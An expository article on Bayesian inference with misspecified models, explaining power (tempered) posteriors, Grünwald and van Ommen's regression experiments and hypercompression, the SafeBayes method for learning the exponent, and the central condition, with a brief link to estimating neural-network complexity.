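# Tempered and generalized Bayesian posteriors when the model is wrong, and what they imply for measuring the complexity of neural networks

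## Bayes' rule with a wrong model, and the exponent on the likelihood

Bayesian inference is a way to learn a statistical model's unknown numbers, called parameters, from data. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that gives how plausible each parameter value is before the data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the model at a given parameter value. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to add up to one. The result is the posterior, which gives how plausible each value is after the data arrive. The rule assumes that some parameter value describes how the data arose. Almost no real model meets that assumption, and statisticians have proposed several repairs. A common one, called tempering, raises the likelihood to a power before multiplying it by the prior. Researchers who study neural networks also use this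 formula to measure how complex a trained network is.

For example, suppose a model of a coin allows only two values for the probability of heads, 0.5 and 0.8, and the prior gives each value a probability of one half. Ten tosses produce six heads. The likelihood of that sequence is 0.5¹⁰, about 0.00098, at the first value and 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴, about 0.00042, at the second. Because the prior probabilities are equal, rescaling these likelihoods to sum to one gives the posterior probabilities, 0.70 for the first value and 0.30 for the second.

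Now suppose that the coin in fact lands heads with probability 0.6, a value the model does not contain. We can compare the two wrong values by their log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what then happened, so lower is better. Over many tosses, a forecaster who uses 0.5 has an average log-loss of 0.693 per toss, and one who uses 0.8 has 0.778. A forecaster who knew the true value would average 0.673, the lowest possible long-run average. The excess over this minimum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the truth and the forecast, which is 0.020 for 0.5 and 0.105 for 0.8. Because the minimum is the same for every forecast, the parameter with the smallest KL divergence also has the smallest expected log-loss, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

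A model is misspecified, or unrealizable, when no parameter setting gives the distribution that produced the data, and realizable when one does. The two-value coin model is misspecified. Letting the probability of heads take any value between zero and one would make it realizable, but only if the tosses are independent, and real data tend to violate some assumption of this sort. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes that even some very complex models may be misspecified. It also notes that more data generally do not correct a wrong model, whereas the influence of a badly chosen prior fades as data accumulate if the model has finitely many parameters.

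### Where the posterior goes

The log-likelihood is a sum with one term per observation, so for a large number n of independent observations it is close to −n times the expected log-loss. The posterior is therefore roughly the prior times exp(−n × KL divergence), up to rescaling. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) uses this approximation to explain why small errors in a model matter so much in large samples. If a setting's divergence exceeds the minimum by δ, its prior odds against the best setting are multiplied by roughly e^(−nδ). In the coin example, δ is about 0.085. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds on 0.5 against 0.8 are about 4,700 to one, so the posterior puts nearly all its probability on a false value.

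That value is the KL-nearest parameter, also called the pseudo-true parameter, whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. When the model is wrong, the ordinary Bayesian posterior is expected to concentrate there. Berk (1966) proved a result of this kind in what *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) describes as the first study of the question. For models with infinitely many parameters, the basic theorem is in Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006). Its two main conditions are that the prior gives enough probability to distributions nearly as close to the truth as the nearest one, and that the model is not too rich.

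The second condition is harder to meet when the model is wrong. It concerns the ratio of an observation's probability under a rival setting to its probability under the KL-nearest setting, averaged over the true distribution. If the model is right, the nearest setting is the truth, so the true probabilities cancel and the average cannot exceed one, but it can if the model is wrong. For the coin, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 on heads and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 on tails, so the average is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.12. Raising the ratio to a positive power below about 0.38 brings the average back under one. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem uses such powers. It requires that a limited number of groups cover the rivals, and that for each member of a group some power between zero and one bring the average clearly below one. Each group must also contain every mixture of its members, even mixtures outside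 the model.

In the coin example, a mixture of two wrong settings can predict the next toss correctly. Giving 0.5 a weight of two thirds and 0.8 a weight of one third makes the predicted probability of heads exactly 0.6, the true value. With only two settings this does no lasting harm, because the posterior still settles on one of them. In a large model, however, a mixture of settings that are all far from the one nearest the truth may predict better than that one does, and the posterior can stay spread over them, as it did in a regression experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen.

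Prior probability in the right place is not enough either, as two examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) show. A distribution can come close to the smallest attainable divergence without resembling the distribution that attains it. This problem does not arise in a realizable model, where the smallest divergence is zero and any distribution with a divergence near zero has to resemble the truth.

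How much stronger the conditions are depends on the model. Grünwald and van Ommen call them "substantially stronger" than those for a correct model, referring to general theorems like the two above. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, describe theirs as "comparable" to the usual ones, but they consider smooth models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, a unique nearest parameter value and a loss that curves upward in every direction around it. Newer proofs in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) drop the technical smoothness assumptions but require the log-likelihood to be concave, or shaped like a single dome. So the folk belief that Bayes finds the nearest parameter is close to a theorem for small, well-behaved models, but it needs checking case by case for large or irregular ones.

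Even when the posterior settles in the right place, its width may be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2012 example models observations as normal with unknown mean and variance 1, while the true variance is σ². The posterior is correctly centred near the sample average, but its 95% interval has a half-width of about 1.96/√n whatever σ² is, when it should be 1.96σ/√n. If the true variance is 4, the nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only about 67% of the time.

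### Raising the likelihood to a power

The power posterior replaces the likelihood with the likelihood raised to an exponent η:

power posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η

Here θ stands for the parameters, and the sign ∝ means "equal up to rescaling". The effect is easiest to see for a normal mean. Suppose the model treats each of n observations as normal with unknown mean θ and known variance s², and the prior for θ is normal with mean m and variance v. Apart from factors that do not involve θ, the likelihood raised to η is

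exp(−ηn(x̄ − θ)² / 2s²),

where x̄ is the average of the observations. The exponent and the sample size enter only as the product ηn. Multiplying by the prior gives another normal distribution, whose precision (one over its variance) and mean are

precision = 1/v + ηn/s²

mean = (m/v + ηn·x̄/s²) / precision.

These are the formulas of ordinary Bayes with ηn in place of n, and they are a special case of the ones that Grünwald and van Ommen use for regression with a fixed noise variance. With a hundred observations that average 0.5, noise variance 1, and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, they give:

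| η | Observations count as | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.455 | 0.302 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.498 | 0.071 |

At η = 0 the posterior equals the prior, however many observations there are. At η = 1 it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Values in between give a posterior that is wider than the ordinary one and closer to the prior. When η is above one, each observation counts more than once, and as η grows without limit the posterior shrinks to a single point, the maximum-likelihood estimate, here x̄.

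The same arithmetic holds for the coin. With 60 heads in 100 tosses and η = 0.1, the posterior probability that the coin's chance of heads is 0.5 falls from 0.9998 to 0.70, the same value as for six heads in ten tosses. Miller and Dunson derive the rule for a broad class of textbook models with matching priors, and they interpret the exponent as a change in the sample size. This interpretation applies only to the weight of the data, because the average of a hundred observations is still more accurate than an average of ten would have been.

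When the noise variance is known, the posterior with exponent η is also the one that ordinary Bayes would give if the model's noise variance were s²/η. In the example with the wrong variance, η = 1/σ² therefore restores the correct width. The right exponent is below one when the real noise is larger than the model's, and above one when it is smaller. But Grünwald and van Ommen observe that η and 1/σ² no longer play the same role once the variance is itself unknown. In a model with several parameters, the posterior may also be too narrow in one direction and too wide in another, and Jewson notes that a single number cannot in general correct this.

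Raising the likelihood to a fixed positive power leaves the posterior's target at the KL-nearest parameter, because multiplying every divergence by the same positive number leaves the smallest one smallest. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) summarises earlier theorems showing that, for well-behaved models and large samples, the exponent changes the posterior's variance but not its centre. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (Mildner, 2026) proves concentration results for both ordinary and tempered posteriors, including cases with dependent data and models in which no parameter setting attains the minimum divergence. It also gives a counterexample to a 2009 theorem by Shalizi on how fast posteriors concentrate under misspecification, which is a reason for some caution about older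 citations in this area.

The behavior changes if the exponent η shrinks as the sample size n grows. Ray and colleagues show that the usual normal approximation requires ηn to grow without bound, and that the posterior mean stops tracking the maximum-likelihood estimate closely once η falls to the order of 1/√n. Miller and Dunson deliberately violate the first condition. Their exponent is 1/(1 + n/a), which keeps the effective sample size ηn from exceeding a, a constant that expresses how much error in the data the analyst wants to tolerate. In their example, an experimenter tests whether a coin is fair, but recording errors shift the proportion of heads from 0.50 to 0.51. With enough tosses, ordinary Bayes rejects fairness because of those errors. With a = 1,250, ten thousand tosses count as about 1,100, and the posterior probability that the coin is fair stays high.

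### One exponent, several names

Researchers arrived at this exponent for different reasons, so their notation differs. Work on neural networks borrows terms from physics. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to satisfy physical equations, uses an inverse temperature β as the exponent. Work on prediction with Bayesian neural networks uses the temperature T, with 1/T as the exponent. A posterior is called "cold" when T is below one, which makes it sharper than the ordinary posterior, and "warm" when T is above one.

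| Symbol | Usual name | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| η | learning rate | Grünwald and van Ommen |
| w | learning rate | Jewson |
| α | tempering parameter; the result is an α-posterior, fractional posterior or power posterior | Ray and colleagues |
| ζ | power, between 0 and 1 | Miller and Dunson |
| β | inverse temperature | estimates of a network's complexity |
| 1/T | one over the temperature | cold and warm posteriors |

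The last row does not show that in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) the exponent 1/T applies to the prior as well as the likelihood. For the normal mean, this changes the posterior's width but leaves its centre at 0.495, the ordinary Bayes value in the table of worked values. Tempering the likelihood alone also changes the balance between prior and data. The letter used for an exponent doesn't reliably identify its role either, since Mildner writes β for what most statisticians would call a learning rate. From here on, η means an exponent chosen to improve inference, and β means an exponent chosen to explore how the loss varies around a trained network.

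A neural network that outputs probabilities is a statistical model whose parameters are its weights, and training it on log-loss is a search for the KL-nearest setting of those weights. No setting generates the photographs, sentences or measurements used as data, so the model is misspecified. It is also irregular, because many different settings can compute the same function, so theorems that assume a single nearest parameter do not apply. One measure of such a network's complexity, the learning coefficient, describes how quickly the volume of near-optimal weight settings shrinks as the tolerance on the loss tightens. Researchers estimate it from a tempered posterior with exponent β = 1/log n, so that a million observations count as about 72,000. Some statisticians now use such an exponent as a remedy for wrong models, but here it serves a different purpose. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI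 safety*, sets out the underlying theory on the assumption that the model can represent the true distribution exactly, which a misspecified network cannot do.

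## An experiment in which ordinary Bayes fails: Grünwald and van Ommen's regression

Ordinary Bayes can miss the KL-nearest parameter even in linear regression. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this with simulated data in 2014 and published a shorter version with a clearer explanation in 2017. In their simplest example, the smallest model contains the best distribution, and the prior favours that model. As observations accumulate, the posterior nevertheless moves to larger and larger models that predict badly, and it returns to the smallest one only later. Raising the likelihood to a power of about 0.4 gives good predictions with the same models and data.

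### The design

Linear regression predicts an outcome Y as a weighted sum of known quantities called predictors. The model Mₚ uses the first p of them:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ + noise

Each model has normal noise with mean zero and the same variance σ² for every observation. The models are nested, because setting a model's last coefficient to zero gives the next smaller model. The analysis covers every model from M₀, which predicts a constant, to M₅₀. The posterior is a distribution over the models, their coefficients and σ².

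Grünwald and van Ommen chose conventional priors, with coefficients centred on zero. Their prior over models gives M₀ a probability of about 0.56 and M₅₀ about 0.0007, so it strongly favours simpler models. When they repeated some of the runs with equal prior probabilities for all models, the results were indistinguishable from the originals.

In the simplest version of the experiment, a fair coin is tossed for each observation. On heads, the computer draws X uniformly between −1 and 1 and sets Y to pure noise with mean zero and variance σ₀². On tails, X and Y are both zero. The predictors are polynomials in X, so Mₚ fits a curve of degree p.

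The true curve is the flat line Y = 0, which M₀ contains. The only false assumption is that the noise variance is constant, when it is σ₀² on heads and zero on tails. The KL-nearest distribution has all its coefficients at zero and a variance of σ₀²/2. It has the smallest expected squared error of any distribution in the models, and its variance correctly gives that error. The points at the origin, which Grünwald and van Ommen call "easy" points, look harmless because they lie exactly on the line that the analysis should find.

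The main runs replace the polynomials with 50 or 100 independent, normally distributed predictors, only four of which affect Y. In half the observations, all the predictors and Y are again zero. In the other half, Y is 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise with variance 1/20, so the best distribution lies in M₄ and has variance 1/40. A control run omits the easy points and uses a noise variance of 1/40 everywhere, which makes the model correct and leaves the smallest attainable squared error unchanged.

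### The results

Ordinary Bayes did very well on the control, with either 50 or 100 predictors. On the data with easy points, with 50 predictors, its expected squared error was about 0.075 until roughly 100 observations, about three times the smallest attainable value of 0.025. Over that range, the most probable model had far too many predictors, and the posterior was overconfident, implying smaller errors than actually occurred. Ordinary Bayes then recovered, but with 100 predictors it needed a much larger sample to do so. Adding useless predictors therefore did harm only when the model was wrong.

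Grünwald and van Ommen chose the exponent η with SafeBayes, their method for setting it from the data, and it was close to 0.4 in most of the main runs. The tempered posterior soon found the right four predictors. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control to reach a given squared error, as one would expect when half the observations carry almost no information. On the control, it was slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

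The polynomial example gives the clearest evidence about the cause. With 100 points, about 50 of them at the origin, ordinary Bayes fitted a curve that swung away from the true line, which is flat at zero, though less wildly than the maximum-likelihood fit did. The tempered posterior, again with η at about 0.4, stayed close to the true line. Ordinary Bayes did as well as the tempered posterior once Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at the origin, all of which lay exactly on the true line.

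They also ran Bayesian ridge regression, which here means fitting M₅₀ without choosing between models. Ordinary Bayes recovered in this case too, but slowly. In the *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"*, Grünwald and van Ommen describe its average coefficients as "ridiculous" at sample sizes below 300. Tempering with exponent η gives the same posterior mean as ordinary Bayes with the prior variance of the coefficients multiplied by η, so a small exponent pulls the coefficients harder towards zero. The tempered posterior predicts better because of this shift in its centre. The theorems in which the exponent does not move the posterior's centre concern samples that are large relative to the number of parameters, and here there are 50 coefficients and at most a few hundred observations.

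In the control run for ridge regression, the tempered posterior also beat ordinary Bayes, even though the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen traced this to a prior under which coefficients are typically much larger than the true ones. When they drew the true coefficients from the prior, ordinary Bayes did at least as well as any other method. Part of the gain from tempering in ridge regression therefore comes from offsetting a poor prior. The runs that average over models are better evidence about misspecification, because ordinary Bayes did well in their control run.

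Other standard methods for choosing a model also had trouble. Grünwald and van Ommen tried AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise a model for its number of parameters, and three forms of cross-validation, which tests a model on observations left out of the fit. AIC and generalised cross-validation chose models about as large as those of ordinary Bayes, made similar errors and recovered less well. Leave-one-out cross-validation kept choosing models that were too large. BIC and ten-fold cross-validation eventually found the right model. For all five methods the error rose before it fell, and below 150 observations none did nearly as well as the tempered posterior.

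### Why a mixture of bad distributions can win

As the earlier coin example showed, two wrong forecasts can average out to the right one, which has a lower log-loss. If a coin lands heads half the time and the model contains only the biases 0.25 and 0.75, each bias has an expected log-loss of −½ ln 0.25 − ½ ln 0.75 = 0.837 nats per toss (a nat is the unit of log-loss under natural logarithms). An equal mixture of the two gives heads a probability of 0.5, so its expected log-loss is ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the lowest possible.

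The mixture can beat both members because the model is not convex. A convex model contains every mixture (weighted average) of its distributions. The regression models do not, since a mixture of two normal distributions with different centres can have two peaks, and a normal distribution has only one. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if some mixture of the model's distributions is closer to the truth, in KL divergence, than the best single one, and "benign" if none is. Misspecification of a convex model is always benign. But making the regression models convex would require allowing every mixture of normal distributions as the noise, which is impractical.

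A Bayesian forecast is a mixture, because it averages the forecasts of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. When it predicts the observations one after another, its total log-loss, also called the free energy, equals minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the data's probability averaged over the prior. If a setting has prior weight w, the marginal likelihood is at least w times the probability that setting gives the data, so the Bayesian total can exceed the setting's own total by at most ln(1/w). For the two-bias coin, the excess is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, however many tosses there are. A 1998 result by Barron extends the argument to continuous parameters. In the main regression runs, it limits the expected excess over the best distribution to about 3 ln n plus a constant, and 3 ln n is only 14 nats at 100 observations.

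This argument holds even if the model is wrong, but it limits only how much worse the Bayesian forecast can be than the best distribution, not how much better. If no mixture can beat the best distribution on average, the limit forces the Bayesian forecast towards that distribution. If some mixture can, the forecast may do well while the posterior puts its weight on distributions that are each far worse than the best one but make up for each other's errors.

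Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the Bayesian forecast has a lower total log-loss than the best single distribution. The name comes from data compression, where log-loss measures the length of a code. In the run they plotted, the Bayesian forecast was ahead by more than 30 nats at about 90 observations. If the best distribution were the truth, the ratio of the Bayesian probability of the data to the true probability would average exactly one, so the chance that it reached e³⁰ would be at most e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A lead of this size is therefore very strong evidence that the model is wrong. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) describes hypercompression as possible only for models that are both non-convex and misspecified.

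### Good log-loss with bad squared error

For any single distribution in the regression models, log-loss and squared error are tied together:

expected log-loss = expected squared error / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

At a given σ², the two rise and fall together. The formula assumes that σ² is the same at every X, but the variance of a mixture can vary with X. Grünwald and van Ommen examined the Bayesian forecast after 50 observations of the polynomial example. At X = 0, its mean was correct, but its variance was far below that of the best distribution. At most other values of X, its mean was wrong and its variance was, on average, slightly below the best distribution's.

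Large models make this pattern possible. With enough coefficients, a curve can pass close to the noisy points, which makes a small σ² plausible. At the origin the predictors are all zero, so uncertainty about their coefficients adds nothing to the variance of the forecast, but elsewhere it adds a good deal. The mixture thus reproduces the actual dependence of the noise on X, which no single distribution in the models can express.

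An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the best distribution has variance v, so the noisy points have variance 2v. Let the Bayesian forecast have variance v/10 at the origin, and variance v with a mean that is off by √v at the noisy points. Compared with the best distribution, the forecast gains ½ ln 10 = 1.15 nats at the origin and loses v/(2v) = 0.5 nats at the noisy points. Each kind of point occurs half the time, so the net gain is 0.33 nats per observation, or about 29 nats over 90 observations. However, the forecast's expected squared error is 1.5v, compared with v for the best distribution.

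Fixing the noise variance in advance tests this explanation, because the forecast's variance then can't fall below that value anywhere. A value well above the best one should rule out the gain at the origin. When Grünwald and van Ommen fixed it at three times the best value, averaging over models worked well, but at a third of the best value it failed again. Fixing a large variance does not help ridge regression, where the posterior mean does not depend on the noise variance. This fits with the poor prior being part of the trouble there.

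The posterior gives so much weight to bad distributions because it takes more data to separate good settings from bad ones when the model is wrong, and a bad setting can get far ahead by luck in the meantime. In the two-bias coin model, each head multiplies the odds on 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, there is a 37% chance that one side leads by ten or more. The odds are then at least 59,000 to one in favour of one of two equally wrong values. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, the better value is 0.75, and the posterior eventually settles there. But the chance that heads fail to outnumber tails in 50 tosses is about 10%, compared with about 0.01% if the true chance is 0.75. With many bad settings instead of one, some are likely to be ahead by luck at any given time.

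### A proof for classification

Before the regression experiments, Grünwald and Langford had proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004, journal version 2007) that this kind of luck can make ordinary Bayes fail however much data there is. Their result concerns classifiers, which assign each input one of two labels. To apply Bayes' rule to classifiers, one has to turn them into probability distributions, usually by assuming that a classifier errs with the same probability on every input. This assumption resembles that of constant noise in regression, and it is false in their construction.

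The construction has one good classifier, with an error rate of, for example, 20%, and infinitely many bad ones, each with an error rate of 30%. Every bad classifier is right on the easy inputs, which make up 40% of the total. On the other 60%, each guesses at random, independently of the others. The good classifier errs on 20% of the inputs of each kind.

After 100 examples there have been about 60 hard ones. The chance that a particular bad classifier has guessed all of them correctly is 2⁻⁶⁰, so a list somewhat longer than 2⁶⁰ almost certainly contains one with a perfect record. The theorem assumes a prior that falls slowly along the list, roughly as one over the position, so the lucky classifier's prior is about 60 bits lower than the good one's. The good classifier has made about 20 errors, which lower its likelihood by about 72 bits under the constant-error assumption. The lucky classifier's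 posterior is therefore higher by about 12 bits. Both penalties grow in proportion to the number of examples, so more data do not help. At each sample size the posterior favours some bad classifier, although not always the same one.

In general, the bad classifiers outweigh the good one if their error rate is below H(μ)/2, where μ is the good classifier's error rate and H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ). The gap between the Bayesian and the best error rate can be widest at μ = 0.2, where the Bayesian rate can stay close to 0.36. If the best classifier errs 1% of the time, the Bayesian one can err 4% of the time however much data there is. The theorem covers predictions from the full posterior as well as from the single most probable classifier. Grünwald and Langford also prove that the long-run average error cannot exceed H(μ), which is about 8% when μ = 0.01. Another simple rule, which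 picks the classifier with the lowest guaranteed error bound, does converge to the best error rate with the same prior and data, so the data contain enough information to find the good classifier.

### How far the result carries

There is no such proof for the regression problem. Grünwald and van Ommen say they have not shown formal inconsistency, because a computer can handle only finitely many models and observations. A theorem by De Blasi and Walker guarantees that ordinary Bayes recovers whenever the list of models is finite, and it did recover in the experiments. Recovery came later with 100 predictors than with 50, which suggests that it might never come with infinitely many models, where the theorem's condition fails. This is extrapolation from two cases, though the classification proof shows that permanent failure is possible in principle. Whether Bayes eventually recovers makes little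 difference to an analyst with 80 observations, since the predictions are bad at that sample size.

The data are also contrived. Grünwald and van Ommen call the experiment "evilly chosen", and anyone who plotted the data would notice that half the points coincide. They therefore varied the set-up in many ways. The table gives the results for ordinary Bayes when it averages over models.

| Change to the experiment | Result for ordinary Bayes |
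|---|---|
| Easy points make up a quarter of the data instead of half | Some trouble, but much smaller errors and a quicker recovery |
| Easy points vary, with predictors and noise a fifth of the usual size | The same failure on a smaller scale |
| True coefficients ten times larger | Finds the right model shortly after 50 observations |
| Wider priors that follow published guidelines by Raftery and colleagues | Works well |
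| The same priors, with three quarters of the points easy | Fails again, with errors about 20 times as large as in the original runs |

The failure can occur even when the points do not coincide exactly. Its size depends heavily on how many easy points there are and how strong the real effects are. A well-chosen prior can hide the problem without removing it.

Evidence from real data is thin and mixed. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a 2016 master's thesis by De Heide, which found the same overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution data from London. The noise seems to vary in both data sets, and SafeBayes did substantially better than ordinary Bayes. In an earlier thesis, which Grünwald and van Ommen discuss in the 2014 version, Jansen tried a related method on several real data sets, and ordinary Bayes did somewhat better on most of them. They reply that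 this was not a fair test of SafeBayes, because the method was a hybrid that also did poorly on their simulated data. Neither thesis shows how common bad misspecification is in practice.

Ordinary Bayes is safe even with a wrong model if the aim is only to predict the next observation with low log-loss, as in data compression or sequential betting. In these experiments it had lower log-loss than any single distribution in the model could achieve. Grünwald and van Ommen fully accept this, but they recommend a smaller exponent for people who want something else from the posterior, such as a good regression curve or a reliable estimate of its error.

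The Bayesian forecast can be nearly perfect while almost every parameter setting with high posterior probability is far from the best one, so a good forecast is not enough for people who want to interpret the parameters. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that a mild form of this problem, which they call spurious compression, can occur even when the model is correct. The forecast then approaches the truth, but the distributions that make it up do not, so an interval that contains 95% of the posterior gives little information about where the best parameter lies. In that case any exponent slightly below one prevents the problem. When the model is badly wrong, the exponent may have to be much smaller, and how small depends on the unknown truth.

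## SafeBayes: learning the exponent from the data, and when a small exponent is enough

Tempering a posterior requires choosing the exponent η without knowing the true distribution. SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, predicts the observations one at a time under a range of exponents and keeps the exponent for which single parameter settings drawn from the posterior predict best on average. Related theorems show that if η is below a critical value, the posterior concentrates near the parameter closest to the truth in KL divergence, which this section calls the best parameter. The critical value depends on both the model and the truth, and in some problems no positive exponent is small enough.

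### The algorithm

The analyst supplies the data in some order, a model, a prior and a loss function, usually log-loss. The algorithm has five steps:

1. List the candidate exponents, starting at 1 and shrinking by a constant factor. In their main regression runs, Grünwald and van Ommen used a factor of 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, which gives 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. Take one candidate η and set its running total to zero.
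3. For each observation in turn, compute the power posterior with exponent η from the earlier observations only. Work out the loss on the new observation of a parameter drawn at random from that posterior, averaged over the draw, and add it to the total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other candidate.
5. Choose the candidate with the lowest total, or the largest such candidate if there is a tie.

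The analyst then computes the power posterior from all the data with the chosen exponent.

### Averaging losses instead of probabilities

Step 3 contains the only change from ordinary Bayesian practice. The log-loss of an ordinary Bayesian forecast comes from the averaged probability of the next observation y. SafeBayes takes the logarithms first and averages afterwards:

ordinary: −ln(average of p_θ(y))

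SafeBayes: average of (−ln p_θ(y))

Both averages use the posterior from the earlier observations. At η = 1 the ordinary losses add up to the free energy, so choosing η by the total ordinary loss amounts to choosing it by marginal likelihood.

For the earlier coin biases of 0.25 and 0.75, weighted equally, the two scores are 0.693 and 0.837 nats. Their difference, 0.144 nats, is the mixability gap. By Jensen's inequality, the gap is never negative, because the curve of −ln bends upward and so the average of its values at several points is at least its value at their average. The gap is zero only when all the parameters with posterior weight give the observation the same probability. With a weight of 0.99 on the bias of 0.75, the gap on heads falls to 0.004 nats.

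Unlike a mixture, a randomly drawn parameter cannot have a lower expected log-loss than the best parameter, because its expected log-loss is an average of values that are each at least as large as the best parameter's. Hypercompression therefore does not improve an exponent's score in SafeBayes.

Choosing η by the ordinary total does give credit for it. In the main regression experiment, the ordinary total favoured values near 1, while SafeBayes usually chose about 0.4. In ridge regression, choosing η by marginal likelihood gave the best results when the model was correct but very bad results when it was wrong.

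The SafeBayes total also rises if η is too small, because the posterior then learns slowly. Grünwald and van Ommen show this by splitting the loss in two:

average of (−ln p_θ(y)) = −(1/η) ln(average of p_θ(y)^η) + gap at η

Summed over the data, the first term exceeds the log-loss of any parameter with prior weight w by at most ln(1/w)/η, a bound that loosens as η falls. The gap shrinks as η falls. For the evenly weighted coins and a toss of heads, it is 0.144 at η = 1 and 0.055 at η = 0.37. SafeBayes looks for the η that minimizes the sum of the first term and the gap. But a small gap at η doesn't mean that the posterior has settled on one distribution. In the regression experiment, the ordinary gap, between the loss of a random draw and the loss of the mixture, could remain large even at small exponents.

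The algorithm adds up losses over the whole sequence because a posterior can look settled at any one moment and still be unreliable. When the two-bias model is applied to a fair coin, as in the earlier example, the ordinary posterior shifts from one bias to the other whenever the lead between heads and tails reverses. On average, 10,000 tosses produce about 80 ties. Each tie makes the weights equal again and adds 0.144 nats to the total gap, so together they add about 11 nats. Grünwald and van Ommen estimate that the total gap grows like √n here. They also prove that a Bayesian who believes the model expects much slower growth if the model is countable and the ratios between its probabilities are bounded. A large total gap is therefore a sign that the model is wrong.

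### Randomized and in-model versions

The version described so far is called randomized because it scores a parameter drawn at random. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried an in-model version, which scores the single distribution at the posterior mean of the parameters. This version requires the model to contain averages of its own parameters. The two-coin model doesn't meet this requirement, because the average of 0.25 and 0.75 is 0.5, which is not in the model.

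For linear regression with a fixed noise variance, the in-model version picks the η whose predictions had the smallest total squared error, regardless of the assumed variance. The randomized version adds a term for the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients, of order p/(ηn) with p coefficients and n observations. The assumed variance changes the weight of the squared errors but not of this extra term, so a badly chosen variance gives the two the wrong relative weight. This randomized version sometimes did worse than ordinary Bayes.

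Both versions of SafeBayes worked well when the variance was unknown. In ridge regression, the in-model version had the lower squared error, while the randomized version gave a more accurate estimate of its own error. The in-model version was underconfident, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider less harmful than overconfidence.

### The central condition and the critical learning rate

Whether a given exponent is small enough depends on how often bad parameters beat the best one by luck. van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, call the key requirement the central condition. Write θ* for the best parameter. The condition holds at η if, for every parameter θ,

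average of (p_θ(Z) / p_θ*(Z))^η ≤ 1,

where the average is over an observation Z from the true distribution. For independent observations these averages multiply, so the bound also holds for a whole sample. It follows that the chance of θ leading θ* by a/η nats is at most e^(−a), at any sample size.

If the condition holds at one exponent, it holds at every smaller one, and the critical learning rate is the largest exponent at which it holds. A correct or convex model always satisfies the condition at η = 1. Van Erven and colleagues prove that the condition holds at η = 1 exactly when no mixture of the model's distributions has a lower expected log-loss than the best single one. What Grünwald and van Ommen call bad misspecification is therefore misspecification with a critical learning rate below one.

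The two-coin model makes the calculation short. Let the true chance of heads be q, at least one half, so that 0.75 is the better bias. The ratio of the worse bias's probability to the better one's is 1/3 on heads and 3 on tails, and the condition becomes

q × 3^(−η) + (1 − q) × 3^η ≤ 1.

The two sides are equal at η = 0 and at η = ln(q/(1 − q)) / ln 3, and the inequality holds between those points.

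| True chance of heads | Critical learning rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.6 | ln 1.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.37 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | none above zero |

At q = 0.6 and the critical exponent, each head multiplies the posterior odds by 1.5 instead of 3. A correct model with biases of 0.4 and 0.6 would give the same odds, so the exponent in effect replaces two overconfident hypotheses with two that match the noise in the data.

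This affects how often the posterior is badly wrong. Starting from even odds, ordinary Bayes has a 13% chance of at some point favoring the worse coin by more than 100 to 1. With the critical exponent, the chance is 0.8%. If the true chance of heads is 0.75, so that the model is correct, ordinary Bayes has a 0.4% chance of making this error. Ordinary Bayes still recovers in a model this small, so the central condition is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. The protection from using the critical exponent matters more in a model with many bad parameters.

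At q = 0.5 the two coins predict equally well but differently, and no exponent lets us use the data to choose between them. Van Erven and colleagues prove more generally that if the condition holds for some η, all the best parameters must make the same predictions.

For a normal model with a fixed variance and normal data, the critical rate is the model's variance divided by the true variance. In the earlier example, where these are 1 and 4, the critical rate is 0.25, which is also the exponent that gives intervals of the correct width. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2019) extends this ratio to other standard one-parameter families. It shows that the condition fails at any exponent above the ratio and holds at exponents just below it for parameters close enough to the best one. For example, if counts vary twice as much as a Poisson model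 implies, the critical rate is at most one half.

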